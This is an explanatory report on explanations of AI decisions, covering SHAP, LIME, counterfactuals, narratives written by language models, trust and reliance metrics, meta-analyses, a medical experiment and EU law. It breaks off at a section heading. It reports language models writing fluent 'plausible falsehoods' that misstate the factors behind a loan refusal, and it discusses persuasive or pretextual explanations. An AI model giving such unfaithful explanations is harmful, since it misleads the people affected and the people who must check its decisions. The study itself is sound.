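# What Explanations of AI Output Do: Justification, Error-Finding and Persuasion, and Their Effects on Trust, Responsibility and Adoption

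## What is an explanation of an AI's output, and what is it for?

An explanation of an AI's output is information that accompanies the output and is meant to explain why the system produced it or why it is right. It may be a list of weighted factors, a highlighted image or a paragraph of prose. Banks, employers and hospitals use AI systems to assess people, and many of these systems are so complex that nobody can tell why they gave an answer by examining their inner workings. The research field that tries to supply the reasons is called explainable AI, or XAI.

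Woodruff, Anderson and colleagues (2020), in *A cold, technical decision-maker*, trace research on explaining AI output to the 1970s, when researchers recognised that expert systems, an early kind of AI program, needed to explain their conclusions. Interest revived as machine learning spread. Some laws now require explanations, and regulators and scholars often want them for purposes such as challenging a decision or making sure it is fair. Woodruff and colleagues report a growing recognition that explanations serve those purposes poorly.

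### One loan refusal, explained four ways

In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) used a public set of 1,000 loan applications from 1970s Germany. They trained a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, to predict which applicants were bad credit risks, and they set the threshold for refusal at a predicted risk of 25%. The model predicted a 70% risk for one applicant, who had between 0 and 200 marks in a checking account and wanted 48 months to repay the loan. The average among approved applicants was around 18 months.

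A *feature attribution* explains the refusal by scoring each feature, meaning each piece of information about the applicant that the model used. The most widely used method, SHAP, compares the model's output with and without a given feature, for every combination of the other features, and averages the differences. A score of +0.135 means that the feature raised the predicted risk by 13.5 percentage points. The model's average prediction plus the scores of all the features equals the prediction for this applicant. In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, Pratama and Tseng (2026) applied SHAP and its main alternative, LIME, to a newer set of 32,581 loan applications. LIME makes many slightly altered copies of one application, runs the model on each, and fits a simple weighted sum of the features to the results, counting the copies closest to the original most. The weights in that sum are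 the features' scores.

A *counterfactual explanation* states what would have had to be different for the decision to go the other way. In lending it might read "with 5,000 more in income you would have been accepted". For the German applicant it might name a shorter loan. A program can find one by changing the inputs until the model's answer flips, usually looking for the smallest change that works. Woodcock, Mittelstadt and colleagues (2021), in *The Impact of Explanations on Layperson Trust*, note that some researchers recommend counterfactuals for people without technical training because they limit how much the reader has to take in.

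An explanation by *similar past cases* shows the application in the training data that most resembles the new one, along with its outcome. The applicant might see the file of an earlier borrower who also wanted a four-year loan, also had little money in the bank, and defaulted. Woodcock and colleagues give the example of a program that reads mammograms. An attribution would highlight the areas of the scan that most influenced the result, and a similar case would be another woman's scan. Someone without training in radiology could not judge either explanation.

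Finally, a language model can write a *narrative explanation* in ordinary prose. Van den Bulck and colleagues gave a language model the three features with the largest SHAP scores, the applicant's details, the typical values among accepted applicants, the predicted risk and the threshold, and asked it for an account of at most 250 words. The version from Claude Sonnet 4.6 begins with the 70% risk, gives the length of the loan as the most important factor against the applicant and the checking account as the next, and adds that the applicant's credit history counted in their favour. Earlier studies had found that lay readers prefer this kind of text to raw scores such as "+0.135", which few applicants know how to interpret.

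### Whether the explanation matches the model

SHAP scores, LIME scores and narratives are *post-hoc explanations*, meaning that a separate method produces them after the output and approximates what the model did. They can therefore misdescribe the model even when its output about the applicant is correct. An explanation's *faithfulness* is how accurately it describes what produced the output.

Some explanations are easier to check for faithfulness than others. Anyone with access to the model can test a counterfactual by running the model on the changed application, although a true counterfactual shows only one of many changes that would alter the outcome. When an explanation cites a similar case, the case is a real record, but the model may not have used the resemblance in its calculation. Attributions are harder to test because there is no list of the model's "real" reasons to compare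 them with. One rough test is whether two methods agree. In Pratama and Tseng's system, SHAP and LIME shared eight of their top ten features but ordered them differently, and the feature that LIME ranked first came eleventh under SHAP.

An attribution can also describe the model accurately and still mislead the reader about the decision. In the same system, a past default on the applicant's record ranked 16th out of 17 features. Past defaults did affect the outcome, but through the lender's internal loan grade, which already took them into account, so the separate entry had little effect on the model's output. A refusal letter based on these scores would leave out the defaults.

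Narratives add another step at which errors can occur. Van den Bulck and colleagues had five language models explain 400 unfavourable decisions in lending, employment and education, and checked whether each narrative correctly stated if each main factor counted for or against the person. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 98.6% of these directions right and GPT-4.1 got 94.4%, while the two smallest models, Ministral 14B and GPT-4o mini, got 76.2% and 71.2%. In 86% of the errors, the narrative presented something that had helped the person as a reason for the decision against them. The researchers call such statements "plausible falsehoods". In one dataset, having one to five years of work experience always counted in an employee's favour, but GPT-4o mini presented it as a point against the employee in 37 of 39 narratives, an error that is easy to believe because more experience sounds better.

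Pratama and Tseng found the same fault in a narrative about an applicant who earned $92,000 a year and wanted to borrow $92,000 for a business venture. The model put the risk of default at 94%. The narrative attributed the risk to the applicant's age, income and venture plans, all of which had lowered the prediction, and omitted the size of the loan, which was by far the largest factor. This was one case with a small language model, so it gives no error rate, but the text was fluent and would have passed a casual reading. Leaving the scores out of the prompt does not help. *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools in Credit Risk* (2026) compared language models' own rankings of the important features with rankings derived from the credit model, and found that agreement was generally low. Without the scores, a language model can probably do little more than describe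 how lending decisions are usually made.

### Justifying, revealing faults and persuading

Faithfulness matters more for some purposes than for others, and people wanted explanations for many purposes long before AI. In *The structure and function of explanations*, the psychologist Tania Lombrozo reviewed evidence that explaining changes how probable people think a claim is, how far they generalise from it and what they learn. In a later review, *The Instrumental Value of Explanations*, Lombrozo argued that seeking and weighing explanations helps people predict and control later events, which would make an explanation mainly a tool for learning.

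Tim Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2018) brought this research to the attention of people who build AI systems. Miller stresses that everyday explanations are contrastive. Someone who asks why a bank refused them a loan may want to know why it refused rather than accepted, or why it refused them rather than a neighbour, and the right answer depends on which comparison they have in mind. People also expect one or two selected causes, since a complete list would be useless to them. The explainer therefore has to choose which causes to include, and may have different aims from the recipient. Drawing on Lombrozo's work, Miller notes that explanations also serve to persuade and to assign blame.

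Symptom checkers, apps that suggest a diagnosis and advise whether to see a doctor, show how the goals of an explanation can differ. According to Woodcock and colleagues, the app's explanation is meant to create enough trust that people follow the advice and take pressure off the health system. Users, however, want to know what is wrong with them. Miller even suggests that a less likely but more convincing explanation may sometimes be better, if the aim is to get people to do something beneficial.

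For explanations of AI output, three functions matter most:

- **Justification** gives reasons that show a decision to be correct or permissible, and for which someone can be asked to answer. In Miller's usage, a justification explains why a decision is good and need not describe how the system reached it.
- **Fault-revealing** exposes signs that an output is wrong, so that the reader can reject it.
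- **Persuasion** makes the reader more likely to accept an output, whether or not it is correct.

Other papers classify the purposes of explanation differently. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) distinguishes justification from recourse, which concerns what a person could do to get a different result in future, and from contestability, which concerns the decision already made. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) classifies purposes by audience. Developers use explanations to debug a system, while managers use them to troubleshoot it and justify its output to customers. Neither paper lists persuasion, perhaps because few people would give it as their official reason for wanting an explanation.

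A single text can do all of this at once. Suppose the German applicant had really asked for 18 months and a clerk had typed 48 by mistake. The applicant would read in the letter that a 48-month loan was the main reason for the refusal, see the error immediately and be able to have the decision corrected. A loan officer who has only the file on screen would find the same sentence sensible, since four years is a long time for someone with so little in the bank. An auditor would read it as the bank's stated ground for refusing, which somebody at the bank has to defend. Each reader can compare the sentence with different information, and one theory of when explanations help people find errors is based on this difference.

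The functions can also conflict. A company that wants its staff or customers to accept more of the system's answers has a reason to leave out details that might raise doubts, such as the applicant's good credit history or a prediction that only just crossed the threshold. Someone looking for a mistake would need those details. Pratama and Tseng argue that fluent prose makes the problem worse, because an unfounded reason can be more persuasive than the real one. Their audit did not test this claim, since it did not measure how readers reacted, but experiments could.

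### Trust, reliance and discernment

To test what an explanation does, researchers have to decide what to measure, and measures that sound alike can change in different directions. *Trust* is a person's belief that the AI is competent and dependable, and researchers usually measure it with a questionnaire. *Reliance* is the act of following the AI's answer. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, point out that trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance. A doctor short of time may follow a system they do not much trust, and a doctor who is very confident in their own judgement may overrule a system they think is very good.

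*Overreliance* means following the AI when it is wrong, and *underreliance* means rejecting it when it is right. One common source of overreliance is *automation bias*, the tendency to follow a machine's advice without checking it properly because one assumes the machine is more likely to be right. *Adoption* is the decision of a person or an organisation to start or keep using an AI system. It differs from reliance, since a bank may adopt a system that its loan officers overrule every day.

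Many experiments measure reliance by having participants judge a case alone, see the AI's advice, and then make a final decision. With yes/no questions, this gives eight possible sequences of judgment, advice and decision. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies and found two main ways of scoring these sequences, each used in ten of the studies.

| First judgement | AI advice | Final decision | Scored by the final decision | Scored by the response to disagreement |
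|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Overreliance | Not scored |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Not scored |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Underreliance | Incorrect self-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Overreliance | Incorrect AI reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance |
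| Right | Right | Wrong | Underreliance | Not scored |
| Right | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Not scored |

The last column leaves out every case in which the first judgement and the advice agree. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) explain that if someone thought "yes", saw the AI answer "yes" and stuck with "yes", nobody can tell whether the AI influenced them. The remaining cases yield two ratios. Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which the person switched to the AI's answer, out of those where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance is the share in which the person kept their own answer, out of those where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong. A perfect score on each is 1.

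Schoeffer and colleagues note two drawbacks of the two-step method. In many workplaces people see the AI's recommendation straight away, and making people commit to an answer first may anchor them to it. A simpler measure, *discernment*, works with or without a first judgement. It is the rate at which people follow the AI when it is right, minus the rate at which they follow it when it is wrong. Someone who accepts every answer has a discernment of zero, as does someone who decides by tossing a coin.

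### An invented example with 100 cases

Suppose people decide 100 yes/no cases with the help of an AI that is right on 80 of them. All the numbers in this example are invented. Each case has only two possible answers, so rejecting a wrong answer means choosing the right one. The number of correct decisions is therefore the number of right AI answers people follow plus the number of wrong ones they reject.

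In the *prediction-only* condition, people see the AI's answer without an explanation. They follow it in 75% of the 80 cases where it is right and 50% of the 20 where it is wrong, so they make 60 correct decisions and catch 10 errors, for a total of 70. A persuasive explanation makes people accept more right and wrong answers, 85% and 75% respectively, so the total is 68 plus 5, or 73. With a fault-revealing explanation, people follow 80% of the right answers and only 25% of the wrong ones, so the total is 64 plus 15, or 79.

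| What people see | Follow AI when right | Follow AI when wrong | Discernment | Correct decisions, AI right on 80 | Correct decisions, AI right on 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 75% | 50% | 25 points | 70 | 62.5 |
| Persuasive explanation | 85% | 75% | 10 points | 73 | 55 |
| Fault-revealing explanation | 80% | 25% | 55 points | 79 | 77.5 |

With the persuasive explanation, people get three more cases right, but their discernment falls from 25 points to 10. They are worse at spotting the AI's errors, yet their accuracy improves because the AI is usually right and they follow it more often. The explanation would look like a success if a study reported only accuracy.

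The gain from the persuasive explanation depends on how often the AI is right. Compared with the prediction alone, the explanation adds correct decisions in 10% of the cases where the AI is right and loses them in 25% of the cases where it is wrong. With 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones, people gain eight correct decisions and lose five. With 50 of each, they gain 5 and lose 12.5, so their total falls from 62.5 to 55. They break even when the AI is right about 71% of the time. A system that does well on average may do much worse on unusual cases or when conditions change, and its users may have no way of knowing. With the fault-revealing explanation, people do almost as well when the AI gives 50 right answers as when it gives 80.

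Even with the fault-revealing explanation, people make 79 correct decisions, one fewer than the 80 they would get by accepting every answer. Better discernment does not guarantee *complementary performance*, in which a person and an AI together do better than either would alone. How often people follow the AI overall is also a poor guide to how many decisions they get right. In the 80-case version, people shown the prediction alone follow the AI on 70 cases and people shown the fault-revealing explanation follow it on 69, yet the second group makes nine more correct decisions.

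Schoeffer and colleagues show formally that an explanation can raise accuracy solely by getting people to follow the AI more often. They therefore recommend that researchers report reliance and decision quality separately. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) separates the two differently, splitting the shortfall in people's decisions into a part due to relying on the AI too much or too little and a part due to failing to tell good advice from bad.

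Real experiments have produced patterns like those in the invented examples. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022), Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues ran a pilot study in which 121 people judged 12 loan applications with an AI that was right on eight. Some participants also saw the profit or loss the AI expected from each choice. These participants tended to follow the AI more often than people who saw no explanation, especially when it was wrong. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) tested several ways of helping people check facts in cases where the AI was not very confident. Some helped most when the AI was right and did most harm when it was wrong, so overall accuracy did not improve. When people saw only the evidence the AI had gathered, without its verdict, their accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3% on the cases the AI got right.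 On the cases it got wrong, they did no worse than people without the evidence.

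## Do explanations raise trust, and do people decide better with them?

Meta-analyses, which average results across many studies, suggest that people trust explainable systems slightly more, but that explanations add little to the accuracy of their decisions when they can already see the AI's answer. However, these averages cover very different tasks and can hide opposite effects. In an experiment with medical students, explanations improved decisions when the AI was right and made them worse when it was wrong.

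### The link with trust

Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, pooled 90 studies and found a correlation of about 0.2 between a system's explainability and people's trust in it, which means that explainability accounts for about 4% of the variation in trust. They call the correlation moderate in the abstract, but on their own scale anything between 0.1 and 0.3 is weak.

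The 95% confidence interval for the average correlation is narrow, from 0.17 to 0.22. Results from individual studies vary far more, and about 78% of the variation between them reflects real differences rather than chance. Atf and Lewis estimate the variance of the true correlations at 0.009, which implies that about 95% of them lie between 0.01 and 0.38, so in some settings explainability is almost unrelated to trust.

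The studies covered many kinds of explainability. Thirty used methods that work with any model, such as SHAP and LIME; 25 used models simple enough to interpret directly; and 20 used visual methods. People saw the results on interactive dashboards in 40 studies and as prose in 25. Sixty studies measured trust with questionnaires. The other 30 used interviews and observation, which do not normally produce a correlation, so their contribution to the average is unclear.

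Atf and Lewis conclude that explainability increases trust, but a correlation cannot establish this. People who already trust a system may rate it as easier to understand. Trust can also have other sources. Atf and Lewis describe a project in Vienna in which residents helped create a tool that showed their carbon footprints. The residents appreciated the detailed account of the calculations, but they trusted the tool mainly because researchers had made it rather than a company.

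Atf and Lewis also distinguish "trust enforcement", presenting selected information to make people trust a system, from "trust empowerment", giving people all the relevant information and letting them decide. They count both as trust, so we can't tell from the correlation whether people understood the systems better or were simply persuaded.

### The effect on accuracy

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) pooled 33 studies in which people classified cases, for example by judging whether a review was fake. It compared people who had an AI's prediction and an explanation with people who had no AI, and with people who had only the prediction. *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) made the same two comparisons with nine articles.

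Both meta-analyses report the effect as a standardised mean difference, which is the gap between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation. The standard deviation measures how much individual scores vary. If it is 10 percentage points of accuracy, an effect of 0.52 is a difference of about five points and an effect of 0.09 is about one point.

| Comparison | Meta-analysis | Participants | Effect | 95% confidence interval |
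|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained AI against no AI | Schemmer and colleagues | 5,083 | 0.59 | 0.39 to 0.79 |
| Explained AI against no AI | Haag | 4,589 | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| Explained AI against prediction alone | Schemmer and colleagues | 999 | 0.07 | −0.15 to 0.30 |
| Explained AI against prediction alone | Haag | 7,706 | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |

The comparison with no AI cannot isolate the effect of the explanation, because it adds the prediction and the explanation at the same time. A vendor could truthfully claim that people decide much better with its explained AI even if the explanations contributed nothing. The relevant comparison is with the prediction alone, and Schemmer and colleagues found no significant gain there. Haag's estimate is almost the same size but is statistically significant, mainly because Haag had far more data.

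Even this small gain may be an overestimate. Haag rated each study's risk of bias with a tool designed for medical trials, which looks for problems such as unclear assignment to groups or participants excluded after assignment. In the comparison with the prediction alone, the effect was 0.05 in low-risk studies, 0.11 in studies with some concerns and 0.28 in high-risk studies. Without the high-risk studies, the average fell to 0.07 and was no longer significant. Only four of the 33 studies were high-risk, so the 0.28 is uncertain. The pattern did not appear in the comparison with no AI, where low-risk studies reported the larger gains.

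The type of explanation made no clear difference. Compared with the prediction alone, the effect was 0.11 for feature attributions, 0.07 for similar cases and −0.02 for counterfactuals, but differences of this size could easily be due to chance.

### How trust can rise while decisions barely improve

Trust questionnaires measure people's general opinion of a system, but good decisions require people to judge which of its answers to accept. Raees and Papangelis point out that people may report high trust simply because the system tends to agree with them. Schemmer and colleagues describe an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which people judged the fat content of meals from photographs. Explanations that used similar examples helped people spot the AI's errors better, but people preferred rule-based explanations and trusted them more.

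Accuracy can mislead too, because people often improve just by following an AI that is better than they are. In another experiment that Schemmer and colleagues summarise, people tried to identify fake hotel reviews. They were right about 60% of the time on their own and 72% of the time when they saw the AI's prediction with the most telling words highlighted. The AI alone did better, so on average they would have been right more often if they had accepted all its answers.

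*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) uses the term "blind-adherence paradox" for the kind of gain shown in the invented 100-case example. Participants received advice about cars from an AI that combined several types of data. Explanations made them more likely to follow correct advice but did not significantly change how often they overrode incorrect advice, and they got no better at telling the two apart. This may be because the explanations described how the AI had reached its advice but added no evidence about the car.

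Whether an explanation seems to help therefore depends on what researchers measure. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 16 reported the accuracy of final decisions and eight reported how often people agreed with the AI. Thirteen measured overreliance, but only eight measured underreliance. If a study measures only overreliance, an explanation that makes people distrust the AI altogether will look like a success.

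Researchers also disagree about how to label the same behaviour. If someone is wrong at first, sees correct advice and switches to it, this would count as appropriate reliance in most of the 22 studies. Two studies instead used what Raees and Papangelis call the "dominance view", which concerns whether the technology's influence over people is beneficial or detrimental. Under that view, the switch is "beneficial over-reliance", because the person deferred to the AI but gained from it.

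The two main ways of scoring reliance can give different results because only one counts cases where the person had already made the same mistake as the AI. An explanation could therefore appear to reduce overreliance in one study and to have no effect in another. Raees and Papangelis list feature-based and example-based explanations among the interventions with no effect on appropriate reliance.

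### An experiment that separated right advice from wrong

In *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested explanations on 257 medical students in Wuhan, China. Each student had to pick the right drug from five options in 15 patient cases taken from a bank of exam questions. GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, gave advice that was right 73.4% of the time. The students had scored 61.7% on similar questions without help.

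For each case, the students first divided 100 percentage points among the five drugs by how likely they thought each was to be correct. They then predicted how much the AI's advice would change their certainty, saw the advice and divided the points again. The researchers randomly assigned students to receive the advice with or without an explanation, and either as a single recommendation or as percentages, such as 70% for one drug and 30% for another. Students earned the most money, on average, by reporting their honest beliefs.

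The researchers measured accuracy as the number of points a student gave to the correct drug. When the AI was right, explanations raised accuracy from 87.4% to 93.7%. When the AI was wrong, they lowered it from 14.3% to 9.4%. The researchers call this the "AI transparency paradox". Because the AI was usually right, explanations still increased accuracy by 3.3 percentage points overall.

If these two effects stayed the same, explanations would improve average accuracy whenever the AI was right more than 44% of the time. With an AI that was right 90% of the time, the gain would be about five percentage points. But average accuracy counts all errors equally, and a hospital might care more about the new mistakes that explanations cause than about the ones they prevent.

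In an earlier draft, *AI Transparency Paradox*, the researchers also split the results by whether the student's first choice was correct.

| First choice | AI advice | Accuracy before advice | After advice alone | After advice with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 85.6% | 96.2% | 96.8% |
| Right | Wrong | 79.9% | 35.7% | 21.3% |
| Wrong | Right | 8.4% | 74.6% | 88.4% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 6.1% | 4.9% | 3.6% |

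Whether the explanations look helpful depends on which students are counted. Across all students, they improved accuracy modestly. They raised it by 13.8 points among students who started out wrong and received correct advice, but lowered it by 14.4 points among those who started out right and received wrong advice. Most of the damage in that last group came from the wrong advice itself, which cut accuracy from about 80% to 36% even without an explanation.

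To find out how heavily students relied on the advice, the researchers compared them with someone who updates by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence. Suppose a student gives drug B a 30% chance, and the AI then recommends B. If the AI is right 73% of the time and its errors are spread evenly over the other four drugs, each wrong drug comes up 6.75% of the time. The student's new probability for B should be:

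(0.30 × 0.73) ÷ (0.30 × 0.73 + 0.70 × 0.0675) ≈ 0.82

A student who goes up to 93% instead is acting as if the AI were right about 88% of the time. With explanations, students on average treated the AI as 88.2% accurate when it was right and 79.2% accurate when it was wrong. Khanna and colleagues emphasise that the first figure is 15.2 points above the AI's true accuracy, but explanations account for only 4.3 of those points, because students who saw no explanation already treated the AI as 83.9% accurate when it was right. When the AI was wrong, explanations added a similar 3.4 points.

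Khanna and colleagues attribute this to the way language models produce explanations. The model generates its reasons from the patient's details and its own answer, without information about whether that answer is correct, so the reasons for a wrong answer may sound just as good. In their formal model, an explanation multiplies the weight a reader gives to the AI's answer by exp(λ*q*), where *q* is how good the explanation seems and λ is how easily explanations sway the reader. They assume that *q* is the same on average for right and wrong answers. The similar increases of 4.3 and 3.4 points fit that assumption, but the assumption could fail if the arguments for wrong answers tend to be weaker and readers know enough to notice.

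When the AI was wrong, explanations lowered students' accuracy by 6.6 points if it showed percentages and by 3.1 points if it gave a single recommendation. The researchers had expected percentages to protect students by showing that the AI was uncertain. Explanations removed much of that protection, but among students who saw explanations, those shown percentages were still more accurate on these cases than those given a single recommendation (11.6% against 7.3%).

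AI errors seemed to harm some students more than others. Students who were relatively accurate but unsure of themselves lost 12.4 points, while less accurate but confident students lost only 3.7 points and gained 14.9 when the AI was right. The differences in harm were not statistically significant in the earlier draft's regression, so they are only suggestive.

Khanna and colleagues also estimate that explaining all AI-assisted diagnoses worldwide would be worth $1.82 billion a year, and explaining them selectively $2.59 billion. These figures are unreliable. A gain of 3.3 percentage points on 500 million diagnoses, at $11,000 per error, comes to about $182 billion, a hundred times the first estimate. The researchers also assume that doctors' answers to exam questions predict what they would do with real patients.

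Other medical studies have found a similar split, though the balance of benefit and harm varied. *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reported a trial with 111 novice medical students in which misleading explanations reduced accuracy and correct ones did not significantly improve it. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) found that a language model's explanations helped lay people when the AI was right and hurt them when it was wrong, whereas experienced primary care doctors benefited either way.

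### What the averages can and cannot show

The meta-analyses are good evidence that adding an explanation does not generally make people much more accurate. The upper end of Haag's confidence interval is only 0.16. This evidence applies to the tasks researchers usually study, in which people classify cases with a known answer. The participants are rarely specialists. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used novices and seven simulated the AI.

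An average is a poor guide to what will happen in a new setting. Schemmer and colleagues' prediction interval, which estimates the range of true effects that other studies might find, ran from −0.59 to 0.74. One team in their sample gave people the same type of rule-based explanation in two tasks. Accuracy rose from 70% to 73% when people predicted others' incomes, but fell from 63.9% to 60% when they predicted whether defendants would reoffend. Haag's larger sample was more consistent. When Haag removed five unusual results, most of the disagreement between studies disappeared and the average stayed at about 0.1. Large effects in either direction may therefore be exceptions.

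An average near zero can also mean that gains and losses cancel out. Khanna and colleagues found opposite effects by separating cases where the AI was right from cases where it was wrong. Haag could not test across studies whether the AI's accuracy or the correctness of its explanations mattered, because most studies did not report the necessary figures or varied too little.

The two meta-analyses define explanations differently. Schemmer and colleagues counted a confidence score, such as "85% sure", as a type of explanation, while Haag counted a prediction with a confidence score as AI support without an explanation. If confidence scores help people, Haag's method makes explanations look less useful than they would compared with a prediction alone.

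Haag also left out studies in which people saw explanations only after finishing a task, so the results do not show whether explanations help people learn over time. Explanations might also improve things other than accuracy. A letter explaining why a loan was refused may give the applicant grounds to challenge the decision, even if it does not make the loan officer more accurate.

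## Does an explanation justify the AI's decision?

Most experiments on trust and accuracy study people who use an AI's output to make a decision. The people affected by the decision have a different interest in an explanation. According to the justification account, a bank that refuses someone a loan owes them reasons.

Reasons help the applicant find mistakes in the file and give them something to argue against in an appeal. Having to give reasons also makes it harder for the bank to act on a ground it would be embarrassed to state. Giving reasons also respects the applicant as someone who can weigh an argument and answer it. High accuracy does not remove the case for giving reasons, because if a system is right in 95% of cases, a refused applicant still cannot tell whether their case is among the other 5%.

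### What people want reasons for

In late 2019, Woodruff and colleagues held five workshops, each with 12 members of the public, to explore what people want from explanations. Two were in Germany and one each in Finland, the United Kingdom and the United States. After an introduction to machine learning, small groups discussed hypothetical systems for diagnosing strokes, screening job applicants, scoring credit or helping the police. For each case, the groups compared three systems, and the more accurate ones generally offered less explanation, oversight or opportunity to appeal.

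Participants mostly wanted explanations as a means to another end. One American said, "You need the explanation to make the appeal." Others wanted to find wrong data behind a poor credit score, expose discrimination in hiring, or learn what to do differently next time. A German participant worried that if every employer used the same AI, a rejected applicant could send a thousand applications and fail each time. Some feared that medical knowledge would be lost if a system diagnosed patients without giving reasons. A few said they were the kind of person who needs to know.

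Participants did not want an explanation in every case. Several thought a parking fine needed none if the photograph was clear, and for strokes they often put speed and accuracy first. One American chose the most accurate credit system, which gave no explanations, because they could still appeal and discuss the score with somebody, and they doubted they would understand an explanation anyway. A few participants preferred a less accurate system because they expected its decisions to be easier to overturn.

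Participants also wanted what Woodruff and colleagues call *negotiability*, the chance to ask a decision-maker to go beyond the official criteria, which an explanation alone cannot provide. One participant gave the example of a family left with huge medical bills after their child falls out of a tree. Even if the credit data were correct and the score followed from the rules, the family would still want someone to take the accident into account. But this flexibility may lead to unequal treatment, since some employees may be more lenient than others.

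The workshops show the range of reasons people give, but not how common each one is. The cases were hypothetical, and the researchers sometimes exaggerated the trade-off between accuracy and explanation to get a useful discussion.

### Causes and justifications

An explanation can be faithful to the model and still show that its decision was wrong. Suppose a bank's model refuses a woman a loan but would have approved it if she had lived one postcode away, with the same income and debts. Most people in her postcode belong to an ethnic minority. A counterfactual explanation that names her postcode would correctly identify the cause of the refusal and also give her strong evidence that the refusal was unjustified.

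The opposite can also happen. The bank might search her file after the decision, notice that she has little in savings, and give that as the reason. Low savings are a legitimate reason to refuse a loan, but they are a pretext if the model would have refused her anyway because of her postcode.

A justification that someone can use to challenge a decision therefore has to meet several conditions. The reasons must be true, they must support the outcome, they must have played a part in it, and someone must answer for them. Each of these invented replies to a refused applicant fails on one condition:

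| What the bank tells the applicant | What is wrong with it |
|---|---|
| "You asked for a 48-month loan." She asked for 18 months, and a clerk mistyped it. | The reason is false. |
| "You live in the wrong postcode." She does live there, and it did lower her score. | The reason does not support a refusal. |
| "You have too little in savings." This is true, but the model would have refused her with any amount. | The reason played no part in the outcome. |
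| "The system found your income too low for this loan." This is true and relevant, and it did drive the output, but nobody at the bank can review it. | Nobody answers for the reason. |

Methods such as SHAP and LIME directly address only whether a reason played a part in the decision. Someone has to compare the file with the facts to find out whether the reason is true. Whether the reason supports the outcome depends on the law and on what counts as fair lending, and neither can be determined by examining the model.

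Legal scholars draw a similar distinction. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, cite Mireille Hildebrandt's view that European data protection law calls for a justification of an automated decision rather than an account of how the system works. They also cite Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban, who argue that a justification should let people challenge the normative grounds of a decision. An applicant who knows only which number was too low cannot challenge the decision on those grounds.

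### What EU law requires

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to tell people about certain automated decisions and to give them "meaningful information about the logic involved". Articles 13 and 14 cover what an organisation must disclose when it obtains someone's data. Article 15 lets people ask for the information at any time, including after a decision.

Article 22 of the GDPR generally prohibits decisions that rely solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. It allows them when they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. In these cases, the people affected can usually demand human involvement, give their side and contest the decision. The GDPR mentions a right to "an explanation" of a decision only in a recital, an introductory passage without the same legal force as the articles. Bordt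 and colleagues concluded in 2022 that there was no general right to an explanation, and that the EU's Court of Justice would have to settle what the GDPR did require.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22), a mobile phone company had refused someone a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check. The EU Court of Justice ruled on 27 February 2025 that Article 15 of the GDPR entitles people to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data to reach the result. The explanation has to be concise and intelligible, so the organisation cannot just hand over a complex formula or describe every step of the calculation. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell people how far different data about them would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation.

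Companies can't withhold information simply by claiming that it is a trade secret. They must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests. An earlier ruling, *SCHUFA* (2023), established that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. A credit agency therefore can't always avoid Article 22 by arguing that the lender made the final decision.

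The phrase "actually applied" rules out a pretext. But the right to an explanation does not by itself require the reasons to be good. An applicant who learns that a postcode counted against them still has to rely on the right to contest the decision, or on discrimination law.

*Article 86* of the EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, gives people a separate right to ask an organisation for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the part a high-risk AI system played in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must believe that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 can also apply when a human makes the decision based on the system's output. It applies only where other EU law does not already provide the right. The European leasing federation Leaseurope notes that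 systems that assess people's creditworthiness count as high-risk.

Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, the general start date of the AI Act, but it is doubtful whether anyone can use it yet. In July 2026 the EU published amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, that postponed the rules for classifying systems as high-risk but left the date of Article 86 unchanged. The article therefore refers to a category of system whose rules are not yet in effect. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, those rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in areas such as employment, education and access to essential services.

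Another provision could limit the right for much longer. Under the amended text from the Council of the European Union (2026), the Act covers operators of high-risk systems introduced before the new date only if the design of those systems changes significantly afterwards. Read literally, this exempts the credit-scoring systems that banks use today, so a bank that never makes a significant design change might never have to give an Article 86 explanation. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not the design changes. A court might interpret these provisions differently, but for now the GDPR is the safer basis for requesting an explanation.

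### Choosing a convenient explanation

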